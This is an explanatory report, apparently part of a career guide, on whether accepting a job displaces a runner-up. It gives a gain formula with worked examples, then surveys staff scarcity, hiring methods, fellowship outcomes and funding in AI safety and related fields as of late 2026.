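If an employer hires ten people at once and one of them declines, the eleventh-best applicant gets the place. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. The tenth person is therefore easy to replace, but the best of the ten may be far better than the eleventh, and applicants rarely learn where they ranked.

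The time spent managing people has the opposite effect, because it magnifies small differences between candidates. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gives an example in which one candidate would produce $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000, and either would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. The better candidate produces only 36% more, but is worth five times as much after subtracting the manager's time ($50,000 against $10,000). Someone who needs little supervision has a further advantage. Estimates of what two candidates would add should therefore subtract what it costs to employ them.

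### Whether the employer would hire someone else

*Slot hiring vs bar hiring*, an essay on a management blog, describes two ways to hire. In slot hiring, the employer decides in advance how many people it wants and works down the ranking until it has them. In bar hiring, also called threshold hiring, it sets a standard and hires everyone who meets it. Such an employer would leave a post empty rather than hire a runner-up who falls short, but would hire a runner-up who meets the standard in addition to the person who got the first offer.

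Under pure bar hiring, an organisation hires everyone who is good enough, so each person who accepts an offer adds one employee without displacing another candidate. This makes sense when there is plenty of valuable work to do. A town of 1,000 people badly needs one doctor but gains very little from a tenth, so it should hire for a fixed number of positions. In a city of a million, the 1,001st doctor is almost as useful as the thousandth, so a hospital can focus on whether each candidate is good enough.

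Open Philanthropy's recruitment of researchers in 2018 looked more like bar hiring, in which an organisation hires everyone who meets a set standard. According to Koehler and colleagues, more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs, but Open Philanthropy gave trials to about 12 and hired five, although it could easily have paid for more. If one of the five had declined, it might well have hired only four.

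However, if dozens of excellent people cleared the bar in one month, managers would run out of time to train them and the employer would have to raise it. Someone who accepts a job today may therefore keep another person from being hired next year. Most organisations that hire to a bar are probably somewhere between the two models. An applicant can find out more by asking how many people the employer plans to hire and what would make it hire fewer.

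Similar effects occur across a whole profession. If more people are willing to do a job, employers can usually fill it more cheaply and so hire a few more of them. Todd guessed that, after allowing for this, each newcomer adds about half a worker on average. He made an exception for UK barristers because, as he understood it, their number was fixed, so each newcomer would take someone else's place. His guess is very rough, and nonprofits with fixed budgets may respond less than companies do.

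### What the runner-up does instead

The runner-up for a job is free to do something else. 80,000 Hours' *Working at effective altruist organisations* gives a hypothetical example involving three nonprofits. You take a job at GiveWell, which recommends charities. Alice, the runner-up, goes to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Bob, who would have had her job there, goes to Founders Pledge. If you had declined, Alice would have gone to GiveWell and Bob to the Centre for Effective Altruism, leaving the job at Founders Pledge empty, so by accepting you indirectly fill that job.

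The benefit of freeing the runner-up for other work depends on who that person is. Someone who cares about the cause will probably look for other work that helps it, but someone who just wanted a pleasant office job may not. Other useful work also has to be available. Koehler and colleagues imagine a field with only a hundred good jobs, where whoever takes the last one leaves the next candidate with nothing comparable to do.

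Crowding therefore strengthens the simple argument, because when there are hundreds of strong applicants, the runner-up is more likely to be good and more likely to struggle to find another useful job. If Nick's description of the job market is accurate, some rejected finalists may not soon do equally valuable work somewhere else.

### Calculating the gain from accepting

A formula combines these considerations. Let v be your output in the job and o your output elsewhere. Let r be the runner-up's output in the job and s their output elsewhere. Let p be the chance that the employer would hire the runner-up if you declined.

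If you accept, you produce v and the runner-up produces s, so the total is v + s. If you decline, you produce o. The runner-up then produces r with probability p, and s with probability 1 − p, so the expected total is o + pr + (1 − p)s. Subtracting the second total from the first gives:

gain from accepting = (v + s) − [o + pr + (1 − p)s] = v − o − p(r − s)

Suppose v = 10, o = 4, r = 8, s = 5 and p = 0.8. The gain is 10 − 4 − 0.8 × (8 − 5) = 3.6, so accepting the job is better. Under the simple argument, you compare yourself only with the runner-up, which amounts to assuming that the employer would certainly fill the post (p = 1) and that the runner-up would otherwise do nothing useful (s = 0). The gain would then be 10 − 4 − 8 = −2, and you would wrongly turn the job down.

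The next table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before declining became the better choice.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Declining is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Your output in the post (v) | 10 | below 6.4 |
| Your output elsewhere (o) | 4 | above 7.6 |
| Runner-up's output in the post (r) | 8 | above 12.5 |
| Runner-up's output elsewhere (s) | 5 | below 0.5 |
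| Chance that the employer hires the runner-up (p) | 0.8 | no possible value |

Even if the employer were certain to fill the post anyway, the gain would still be 3. But smaller changes can reverse the answer when they occur together. If p rises to 1 and s falls to 1, as might happen in a crowded field, the gain becomes 10 − 4 − (8 − 1) = −1.

When p is 1, the formula rearranges to (v − r) − (o − s), which is your lead over the runner-up in this post minus your lead over them elsewhere. Economists would call this comparative advantage. You could be better than the runner-up at this job and still do more good by leaving it to them, if your lead is even larger in the other work you would do. An excellent policy analyst who is also one of very few people able to run a virus laboratory may be in this position.

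If the employer would fill the post without you, but late, p is between 0 and 1. Suppose you would stay for two years and the employer would need six months to find someone else. That person would do the job for three quarters of the time, so p = 0.75 is a reasonable approximation if the work is about equally valuable throughout. It may be too high for an urgent project, because the work missed in the first six months could be the most important.

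80,000 Hours disagrees with people who use the simple argument to excuse a harmful job because someone else would do the same harm. It argues that the difference could still be large, and that the harm is wrong anyway under most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him. A researcher who believes that a project speeds up dangerous technology can't dismiss that worry just because a replacement is available.

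### Why the chain of replacements has no clear end

The formula includes only you and the runner-up, but the runner-up may also replace someone. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". Comparing yourself only with your immediate replacement (the "Simple Analysis") omits any further replacements.

Suppose the runner-up would produce 5 units in their other job. If they didn't take it, there would be an 80% chance of it going to a third person, who would produce 4 units there and 3 elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the runner-up adds only 5 − 0.8 × (4 − 3) = 4.2 units by taking that job. Using 4.2 for s reduces your gain from 3.6 to about 3.0.

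The third person may replace a fourth, and so on. The chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or leaves a job where they were doing nothing useful. It can also split, since several employers may want the same candidate. Your own alternative has a chain too, so if you would otherwise take a popular post at another nonprofit, o should be lower to allow for the person you would replace there.

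The corrections in this example shrink at each step because each displaced person's two options are fairly close in value. In reality they may not shrink, because someone near the end of the chain might leave the field or start an important new organisation, and nobody could predict which.

Todd and 80,000 Hours advise most people to concentrate on the quality of the organisation and how well they would do the job. Koehler and colleagues argue that replaceability might halve a person's impact, while other uncertainties are much larger. The advice is sensible when comparing a promising organisation with a useless one. But if two good organisations offer you a job, a factor of two could easily decide between them, and it takes little effort to ask each employer what it would do if you declined.

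*Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests talking to the hiring manager about how much difference hiring you would make. A manager who wants you to accept has a reason to exaggerate, so it also helps to ask factual questions, such as whether the organisation has tried to fill the post before, whether it made anyone else an offer, and what happened to the work while the post was empty.

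### What employers say a hire is worth

Several surveys asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to value their staff in money. In an early one, described by 80,000 Hours, respondents named the donation that would make them "indifferent between hiring and not hiring" the last person they hired. The average was between $126,000 and $505,000 a year, and the median between $77,000 and $307,000. The ranges are wide because the question didn't specify whether the donation was annual or a single payment. The lower figures assume a single payment, which 80,000 Hours spread over four years.

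A 2018 survey asked leaders how much compensation they would need today for a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Many named hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some named millions. These figures cover the loss of the employee's work anywhere, not just at the organisation, and don't subtract what a replacement would do. They therefore don't measure how much difference an applicant would make by accepting an offer.

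The most recent survey in the series, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, used a better question. 25 people attending a meeting of the movement's decision-makers imagined a typical hiring round and said what payment would make them "indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant, rather than your most preferred applicant". They also put a price on leaving the post empty, and on a person with the same lifetime potential as a typical hire joining the movement.

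| What respondents valued | Average, junior | Average, senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Such a person joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

For someone with an offer, the most relevant figure is the best applicant's lead over the runner-up. Judging by the employers' answers, this lead is about a third of the value of filling the post, for junior and senior posts alike. In the formula's terms, if v is 10, r is a little under 7. This is a crude estimate, because it divides one average by another, but it is less favourable to the simple argument than the example above.

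A few very high answers pull the averages up. The median extra value of the preferred candidate over the runner-up was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one, roughly half the average in each case. Averages are useful for estimating the total value of many hires, but the median is more useful to someone with one offer. Answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Rethink Priorities notes that organisations' circumstances vary, but some respondents also found the questions hard to understand.

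The respondents' interests could also distort the figures. High figures attract applicants and make an organisation's work look important. But leaders have reasons to give low figures too, since high ones might lead employees to ask for a rise and donors to conclude that their money isn't needed.

A high price may also reflect the organisation's finances more than the employee's value. An organisation that can easily raise all the funds it can use has little reason to give up a good employee for another donation. 80,000 Hours points out that the organisation's leaders could, in theory, imagine giving the donation to a needier charity, but might not think of this when answering.

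Another problem with asking about existing staff is that the organisation has already paid to find and train them. Replacing one means paying those costs again, while an applicant still needs training and may prove unsuitable. The 2024 survey partly avoided this problem by asking about a hiring round. However, respondents had only 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire, and many worked on the movement's funding or public image, so their answers may not apply to an AI research group or a biosecurity laboratory.

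Even so, the high figures aren't absurd. 80,000 Hours gives the example of GiveWell, which at the time had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved GiveWell's recommendations by even a few percent could be worth far more than their salary. Still, 80,000 Hours advises against relying on the figures to choose a job. They are reasonable evidence that leaders often see a real difference between their top two candidates, but they don't measure what either candidate would do elsewhere, which is half of the calculation.

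### Support roles

Operations managers, recruiters and assistants mostly reduce risk indirectly, by helping colleagues do more or better work, so how much they add depends on how many people they help and how valuable those people's work is.

Suppose an organisation has 20 researchers, and a new operations manager saves each of them two hours a week of booking travel, chasing contracts and sorting out visas. That frees 40 hours a week, about as much time as one more full-time researcher would bring, though it reduces the risk only if the research is useful. With five researchers, the same improvement would free only ten hours a week.

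Support staff can add much more when their function is what holds the organisation back. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* describes an advocacy nonprofit whose impact is roughly the product of its fundraising, research and marketing. If their strengths are 8, 8 and 2, the product is 128. Raising research from 8 to 9 increases it to 144, while raising marketing from 2 to 3 increases it to 192. A fairly ordinary marketer might therefore contribute more than an excellent researcher, until marketing catches up.

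Recruiters affect who else joins. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, a 2025 post by someone who runs hiring rounds, argues that recruiters save time for other staff and can design better ways to evaluate candidates. If a recruiter finds a researcher who produces 10 units when the organisation would otherwise have hired one who produces 7, the recruiter has added 3, minus the cost of the search.

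Employees' counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total impact of their work. If a project would collapse after losing either its researcher or its operations manager, each can correctly count the whole project as their counterfactual impact when deciding whether to stay. But a funder who added the two impacts together would count the project twice.

Some support roles are among the best cases for the simple argument. If a competent accountant from outside the field would keep a nonprofit's books as well as you would, and would otherwise work for a supermarket, then r equals v, s is zero and p is close to 1. The gain from accepting is then about −o, so any other useful work you could do would be better. Koehler and colleagues similarly suggest avoiding jobs that someone with no interest in the job's impact would do equally well.

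How much a support worker adds also depends on whether knowing the field makes them better at the job. An operations manager who understands the research can tell which contract is urgent and make more decisions without asking the director. The finance post that a biosecurity charity couldn't fill for a year is a different case, because there was almost no chance of someone else filling it, whatever the accountant's motives. An applicant for a support role can ask whether the employer would consider someone from an ordinary company, and how well the last such person did.

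## Which staff are scarce and how organisations hire

AI safety organisations often receive hundreds of applications for a post and still can't fill it. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article from mid-2026, describes one organisation that had 670 applications for one special projects job, and others whose posts stayed empty for months. It draws on interviews with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists, and with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Most of the professionals came to the interviews through an earlier article on the same problem, so people who had found it hard to get in were probably more likely to take part.

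Hundreds of applications per post are normal in other industries too. According to the *Talent Intelligence Report* (2026) from Gem, which sells recruiting software, employers hire about one applicant in 200 overall and one in 500 in engineering. The number of applications is a poor guide to how many applicants could do the job.

### What a talent constraint is

An organisation is talent-constrained in a role if it wants to hire another person and has the money, but can't find anyone suitable. The constraint applies to a role, not to a whole organisation or field. An institute can turn away hundreds of junior researchers while it spends a year looking for a head of operations.

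A few requirements can rule out almost everyone in a large applicant pool. Suppose 600 people apply to run an AI safety group's operations. One in ten has managed operations before, and one in ten of those knows the field well. Half of the remaining applicants can work in the right city, and half of those pass a work test. That leaves 600 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 people. Another 600 applicants with no management experience would not add any suitable candidates. In practice the number may be lower, because people with long management careers have usually spent them outside the field.

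Employers can also run short of people to supervise new staff. If a research group has four senior researchers and each can supervise three juniors, it has no room for a thirteenth junior, however good. Another senior researcher would contribute their own work and make room for three more juniors. So the claim that AI safety needs more people can be true of senior researchers but misleading for a new graduate, who would mostly be competing for the same twelve places.

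### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funding organisations. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote up the results. MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", so it can't show what share of employers have a particular problem. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS also trains junior researchers for these employers, which gives it a reason to emphasise problems that better training could solve.

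Technical organisations' main problem was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Employers therefore looked for staff who could work independently from the start. They also relied heavily on references from people they trusted, because a bad hire would use up supervision time they couldn't spare. Ordinary academic references carried little weight, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

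Interviewees thought AI tools were raising the standard for junior technical staff. An experienced engineer can see when AI-written code is poorly designed and tell the model how to fix it, while a junior engineer often accepts the code, which someone then has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

MATS sorts researchers into three types, though many people are a mixture. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research, Connectors come up with new lines of research, and Amplifiers help other people get more done. On a project to detect deceptive AI, a Connector might propose a new way to recognise deception, an Iterator might test it on 20 models, and an Amplifier might keep the project on schedule and explain the results to a regulator.

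Most technical employers wanted Iterators in late 2025, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing. In interviews that MATS published in 2024, research groups with 10 to 30 staff already wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report's predictions had held up, so a student probably shouldn't choose a specialism based on the newer ones.

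Other surveys also find that employers want people who can work alone, but they don't find that this takes decades of experience. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on talks with more than ten hiring managers, reports that a few impressive projects can count as a strong track record. It also recommends BlueDot's own course as the way to enter the field. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations for Barnes (2025), *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. Several said that, for roles outside technical research, one to three years of experience in a relevant skill plus a short course or fellowship on AI safety can be enough.

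### Scarcity by role

The broadest public summary of which roles are scarce is a review from spring 2026. It draws on posts and documents from about three years and on conversations with people in the field, including five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. The reviewer had been in AI safety for only four months and acknowledged that much of the material was old, anecdotal or unpublished, and that a few prolific sources, especially MATS, supplied most of the evidence.

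**Technical research and research management.** The reviewer found that junior researchers are plentiful. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the programmes together expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. That is about twice the field's whole workforce in September 2025, which the count given earlier put at 1,100 full-time equivalents. Experienced researchers who can lead others are much harder to find, and research managers are especially scarce. A research manager helps researchers plan, stay on schedule and solve problems, and doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

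The supply of newcomers will probably keep growing. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, published on 30 November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours urged her podcast listeners to move into AI safety, saying "we need literally everybody who can help to help". If mostly junior people respond, employers will have more applications to read but no additional people to supervise new hires.

**Security.** Almost half of the AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, according to an analysis the reviewer cites. Regulators and nonprofits need these skills too, but few programmes taught them in spring 2026. By November there was at least one more, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals listed in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The reviewer wasn't sure how long the shortage would last, because AI models are becoming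 very good at finding security flaws.

**Policy.** The reviewer was least confident about policy, where public information was scarce and old. Many jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Barnes says the hardest people to find include those with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. MATS's interviewees met technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and who could learn this properly only by working in or near government.

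Some employers may be making the shortage of people with government experience worse. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees are "too rigid and rule-bound". This is only one person's experience.

**Operations and field-building.** People in the field distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship. Employers can usually hire an accountant from any industry, but they often want a programme manager who already knows AI safety. The reviewer found senior operations staff particularly scarce, because most candidates were strong in either experience or commitment to the mission, but not both. Field-building roles are even harder to fill from outside the community, where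 hardly anyone has done the work.

When Constellation and Kairos announced the Generator Residency, their programme for non-researchers, in 2026, they estimated that research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts often drew hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five met the basic requirements of commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They counted about 20 research fellowships but only seven for everyone else, with around 300 fellows a year. These figures helped to justify their new programme, so they deserve some caution. In separate interviews, a leader at a small research organisation said finding operations staff wasn't one of its main problems, because it had recently filled a post through a referral.

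How scarce these people are depends on how much knowledge of AI safety the work needs. Constellation and Kairos argue that someone without it would miss good opportunities. But another organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more effective. If that case is typical, employers are rejecting people who could do the job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, more than professional skill. Nobody has compared how insiders and outsiders perform once hired, so the dispute remains open.

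**Grantmaking.** Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grantmakers in spring 2026, and they distributed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They left promising projects unfunded because they had no time to examine them. Funders were expanding quickly: Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team. Some grantmakers started soon after graduate school, although career advisers often describe the job as one for people with long experience. One of these grantmakers argued that people learn less from working in political advocacy than is often expected, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

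This shortage may have become worse since then. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. After the company's stock market listing in late 2026, the head of a philanthropic group warned in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". According to Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (December 2026), funders with new AI money are recruiting from nonprofits at much higher pay. Those nonprofits then have to replace the staff they lose.

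**Leadership.** The reviewer thought the field probably lacked leaders but found only anecdotal evidence, such as some organisations' long searches for a director. The shortage can be hard to see, because a researcher may fill an empty leadership post out of duty. The reviewer found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

### How the hiring process works

Most employers start with an application form and a CV, then use a mix of work tests, interviews, references and trials. A work test is a short sample of the job. A policy analyst might get three hours to write a memo on a bill, and an operations applicant might have to decide which of 20 emails to answer first. In a paid trial, the candidate works with the team for days or weeks.

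*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that hiring managers say they spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate in the first stage. Applicants now use AI to produce CVs that match the advert suspiciously well, and one recruiter spoke to people who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. This makes written applications less useful and gives employers another reason to trust personal contacts.

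Later stages can be very slow. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership, and a work trial. Some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A bad hire can do real damage in a team of six, but each month without a head of operations is also a serious loss for an organisation that expects dangerous AI within a few years.

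Applicants do much of the work in a hiring round. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the unsuccessful applicants spend 1,996 hours in total. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Some programmes have tried to reduce the time applications take. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, shortened its main form in 2026 so that most people could finish it in under an hour.

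A fellowship also works as a long trial. MATS announced that its autumn 2026 programme would run for almost ten weeks. That gives a mentor far more evidence than an interview, and the mentor can later write a reference that employers trust. But some of MATS's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research.

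### How well these methods predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work, where 0 means the scores don't predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Work tests long had one of the best records. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) put their correlation at 0.54. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reviewed 85 years of research and found that a work test combined with a test of general mental ability reached 0.63.

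Newer estimates are lower. The table uses figures from Criteria Corp, a company that sells hiring tests. The last column converts the 2021 estimate into the chance that the higher scorer of two random candidates would also be the better worker, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow normal distributions.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2021 estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
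|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |

(In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers in the same way.)

Most of the fall comes from how researchers correct for a statistical problem called range restriction. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, and those people mostly had high scores. Because their scores are similar, the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker among them than it would among all applicants. The earlier studies corrected for this too much.

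A weak test matters more when the pool is large. Suppose 670 people take a work test whose scores have a correlation of 0.33 with job performance. On average, the top scorer would perform about one standard deviation better than the typical applicant, while the best person in the pool would be about three standard deviations better. An employer can therefore have an outstanding applicant, hire someone who is only good, and conclude that outstanding people are hard to find. Using several selection methods reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

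The figures come from general research on employment, so they may not hold for AI safety. The most relevant evidence from AI safety is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to use MATS's own records from five cohorts. Its companion page, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%) for summer 2026. MATS is selective, though less so than the programmes that take under 3%.

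Applications predicted fellows' performance poorly. Another companion page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compares application data with mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. The application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The page's summary gives the figure as under 25%, which is too low for the last two cohorts. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows, and the ratings are imperfect because mentors who liked a fellow tended to rate everything about them highly.

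The coding test predicted well who got a place but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Range restriction may explain part of this, since applicants with poor scores rarely got in. References from AI safety organisations also helped applicants get places, but they did little to help predict performance once the analysis accounted for other information. This is weak evidence from a small sample, but it suggests that employers may trust such references too much.

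MATS also tested applicants' "research taste", the ability to judge which research is worth doing, by asking them to evaluate an imaginary research project. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those with the top grade as people they might accept, compared with 12% of those graded below expectations. The test results therefore matched mentors' choices fairly well, but those fellows had only just started, so nobody could yet say whether the test predicted good research. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took the test for misusing AI, and those 24 had almost the same average score as the top group.

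Work tests are still worth using because CVs can mislead. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But these hiring methods are imprecise, so a single rejection is poor evidence that someone couldn't do the work.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

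MATS reports that about 80% of its participants before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and about 10% founded an AI safety organisation. A summary of several other programmes also estimated that about 80% of participants went on to work in AI safety, though its author gave reasons to doubt the number.

The figure may not apply to other fellowships. MATS is unusually prestigious, and its fellows spend months with established researchers who can recommend them. A short online programme offers much less of this. Programmes that admit people who are less committed to AI safety may also lose more of them afterwards, although those who stay are more likely to have done so because of the programme.

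Surveys of former fellows can also exaggerate success. *MATS fellow selection* notes that a 2025 survey of MATS alumni was voluntary and attracted mainly engaged and successful people. Suppose 60% of a programme's alumni reply to a survey, and 80% of respondents work in the field but only 40% of non-respondents do. The survey would show 80%, but the true share would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

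The field can also absorb only so many fellows. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026 found full-time work in AI safety, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 posts, more than the whole field had in September 2025. Some fellows will attend two programmes or return to university, and new funding is creating jobs, so the shortage of jobs is smaller than it looks. But 2026 fellows should still expect more competition than the alumni counted in MATS's figure faced.

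### Biosecurity and nuclear policy

These surveys all cover AI safety, so their findings may not apply to biosecurity or nuclear policy. Fellowships are one route into biosecurity, which MATS's *Stream overview* includes among its research areas for winter 2026. But biosecurity employers can also recruit biologists and public health specialists from universities, hospitals and companies. A charity may find a good laboratory scientist more easily than someone who understands both DNA synthesis machines and the rules that govern them.

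In nuclear policy, a lack of money may limit hiring more than a lack of candidates. A group that lost funding when the MacArthur Foundation left the field might have several excellent candidates and no money to hire them, so it would be funding-constrained even if its staff were badly overworked. Some combinations of qualifications could still be scarce, such as technical expertise and an existing security clearance.

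## Where the money comes from and what it means for a job

A new employee usually adds more at a talent-constrained organisation than at a funding-constrained one. If a talent-constrained organisation can't fill a post that costs $150,000 a year, most of that money goes unspent. A funding-constrained organisation would spend it on something else, perhaps another analyst or a larger study, so the new employee adds only the difference between their work and what the money would otherwise have bought.

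Both problems exist in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) claims that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that year, would happily have given the applicants he chose far more money than the round had. An organisation that a large funder likes may have more money than it can use, while another with equally good plans can't pay the people it has found.

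### How to find out which it is

The quickest way to tell whether an organisation is short of money or people is to ask how many posts the board has approved and budgeted for, how many of those are empty, and for how long. Three funded posts that have been open since the spring suggest a shortage of people. If the posts are waiting for a grant, the organisation is short of money. A candidate can also ask what the director would do with an extra $500,000. A director short of money can usually name the person they would hire, while one short of people will probably talk about recruitment.

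Donors often restrict what a grant can be spent on, so a well-funded organisation may still lack money for some of its needs. For example, a laboratory with $2 million for experiments may be unable to pay an accountant.

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. It shows income, spending and net assets, but the public copy usually leaves out donors' names. The latest available return may cover a year that ended 18 months ago. British charities publish accounts that normally explain how much they keep in reserve and why.

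Several funders also publish their grants, and a candidate can compare these records with an organisation's own announcements. For instance, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several supporters behind the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025. Longterm Wiki, which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists a single three-year grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI, dated September 2025. If the announced total includes this grant, as the dates suggest, Coefficient Giving probably provided around nine tenths of it.

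### How long reserves last

People often estimate how long a charity could survive by dividing its cash by its monthly spending. A better formula is:

months = (money free for general use − cost of closing) ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income that would continue)

Suppose a charity has $3 million in the bank and spends $250,000 a month. One donor gives $175,000 a month and smaller donors give the other $75,000. Of the $3 million, $1.25 million is restricted to one project, so the charity can't legally spend it on ordinary salaries. The charity is about to hire five people, who will cost $15,000 a month each. The table shows how long the money would last if the main donor left. Each row adds one consideration to the row above.

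| What the estimate allows for | Money available | Monthly shortfall | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the cash, with no income from anyone | $3,000,000 | $250,000 | 12 |
| Only unrestricted money, with smaller donors still giving | $1,750,000 | $175,000 | 10 |
| The five new employees | $1,750,000 | $250,000 | 7 |
| $250,000 for notice pay and other closing costs | $1,500,000 | $250,000 | 6 |

A director could honestly tell a candidate that the charity has a year of reserves, although six months is more realistic.

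The end date of the main grant matters too. After hiring the five people, the charity will spend $75,000 a month more than it receives. If the grant has 14 months left, that will use up $1.05 million before it ends and leave less than two months of reserves, compared with more than eight without the new posts. A sensible board will start cutting jobs well before the money runs out. Someone joining a fast-growing organisation should ask whether it has already raised the money for its new posts or expects to raise it later.

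### The main funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient's figures in the table come from Coefficient itself and cover technical AI safety, security and field-building. The other figures are mostly an outside analyst's estimates from August 2026.

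| Funder | AI safety funding in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | 2 |

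The same analyst put Coefficient's 2025 total at about $400 million, based on public grants by two of its funds. Coefficient's own figure is lower, perhaps because one of those funds also covers other catastrophic risks. The analyst and Coefficient both put the 2026 total at about $1 billion. Coefficient's biosecurity grants have also grown, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by about September 2026.

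The estimate for Longview assumes that it moved as much money in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is especially uncertain. The Foundation had announced about $130 million in relevant grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes. Its programme on "AI resilience" includes AI's effects on young people, so some of the $250 million has little to do with extinction.

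Coefficient's share of the six funders' giving would fall from about 74% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, even though its own giving would almost triple. The shares are approximate, partly because the funders sometimes give through one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice.

The funders also differ in how they work and what they support. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so an organisation it supports may depend on one person whose name the staff never learn. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. SFF gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who also wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches.

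Lightcone Commons accepts applications from individuals and companies as well as nonprofits. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the form has only four required questions. The platform keeps 3% of the money, and evaluators receive 2% of what goes through them. Lightcone Commons expected to make its first recommendations around 23 October 2026 and its second set in January 2027. Four rounds a year would suit a small group better than SFF's slower process, but a job that depends on the next round is still insecure.

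### Large grants and new employers

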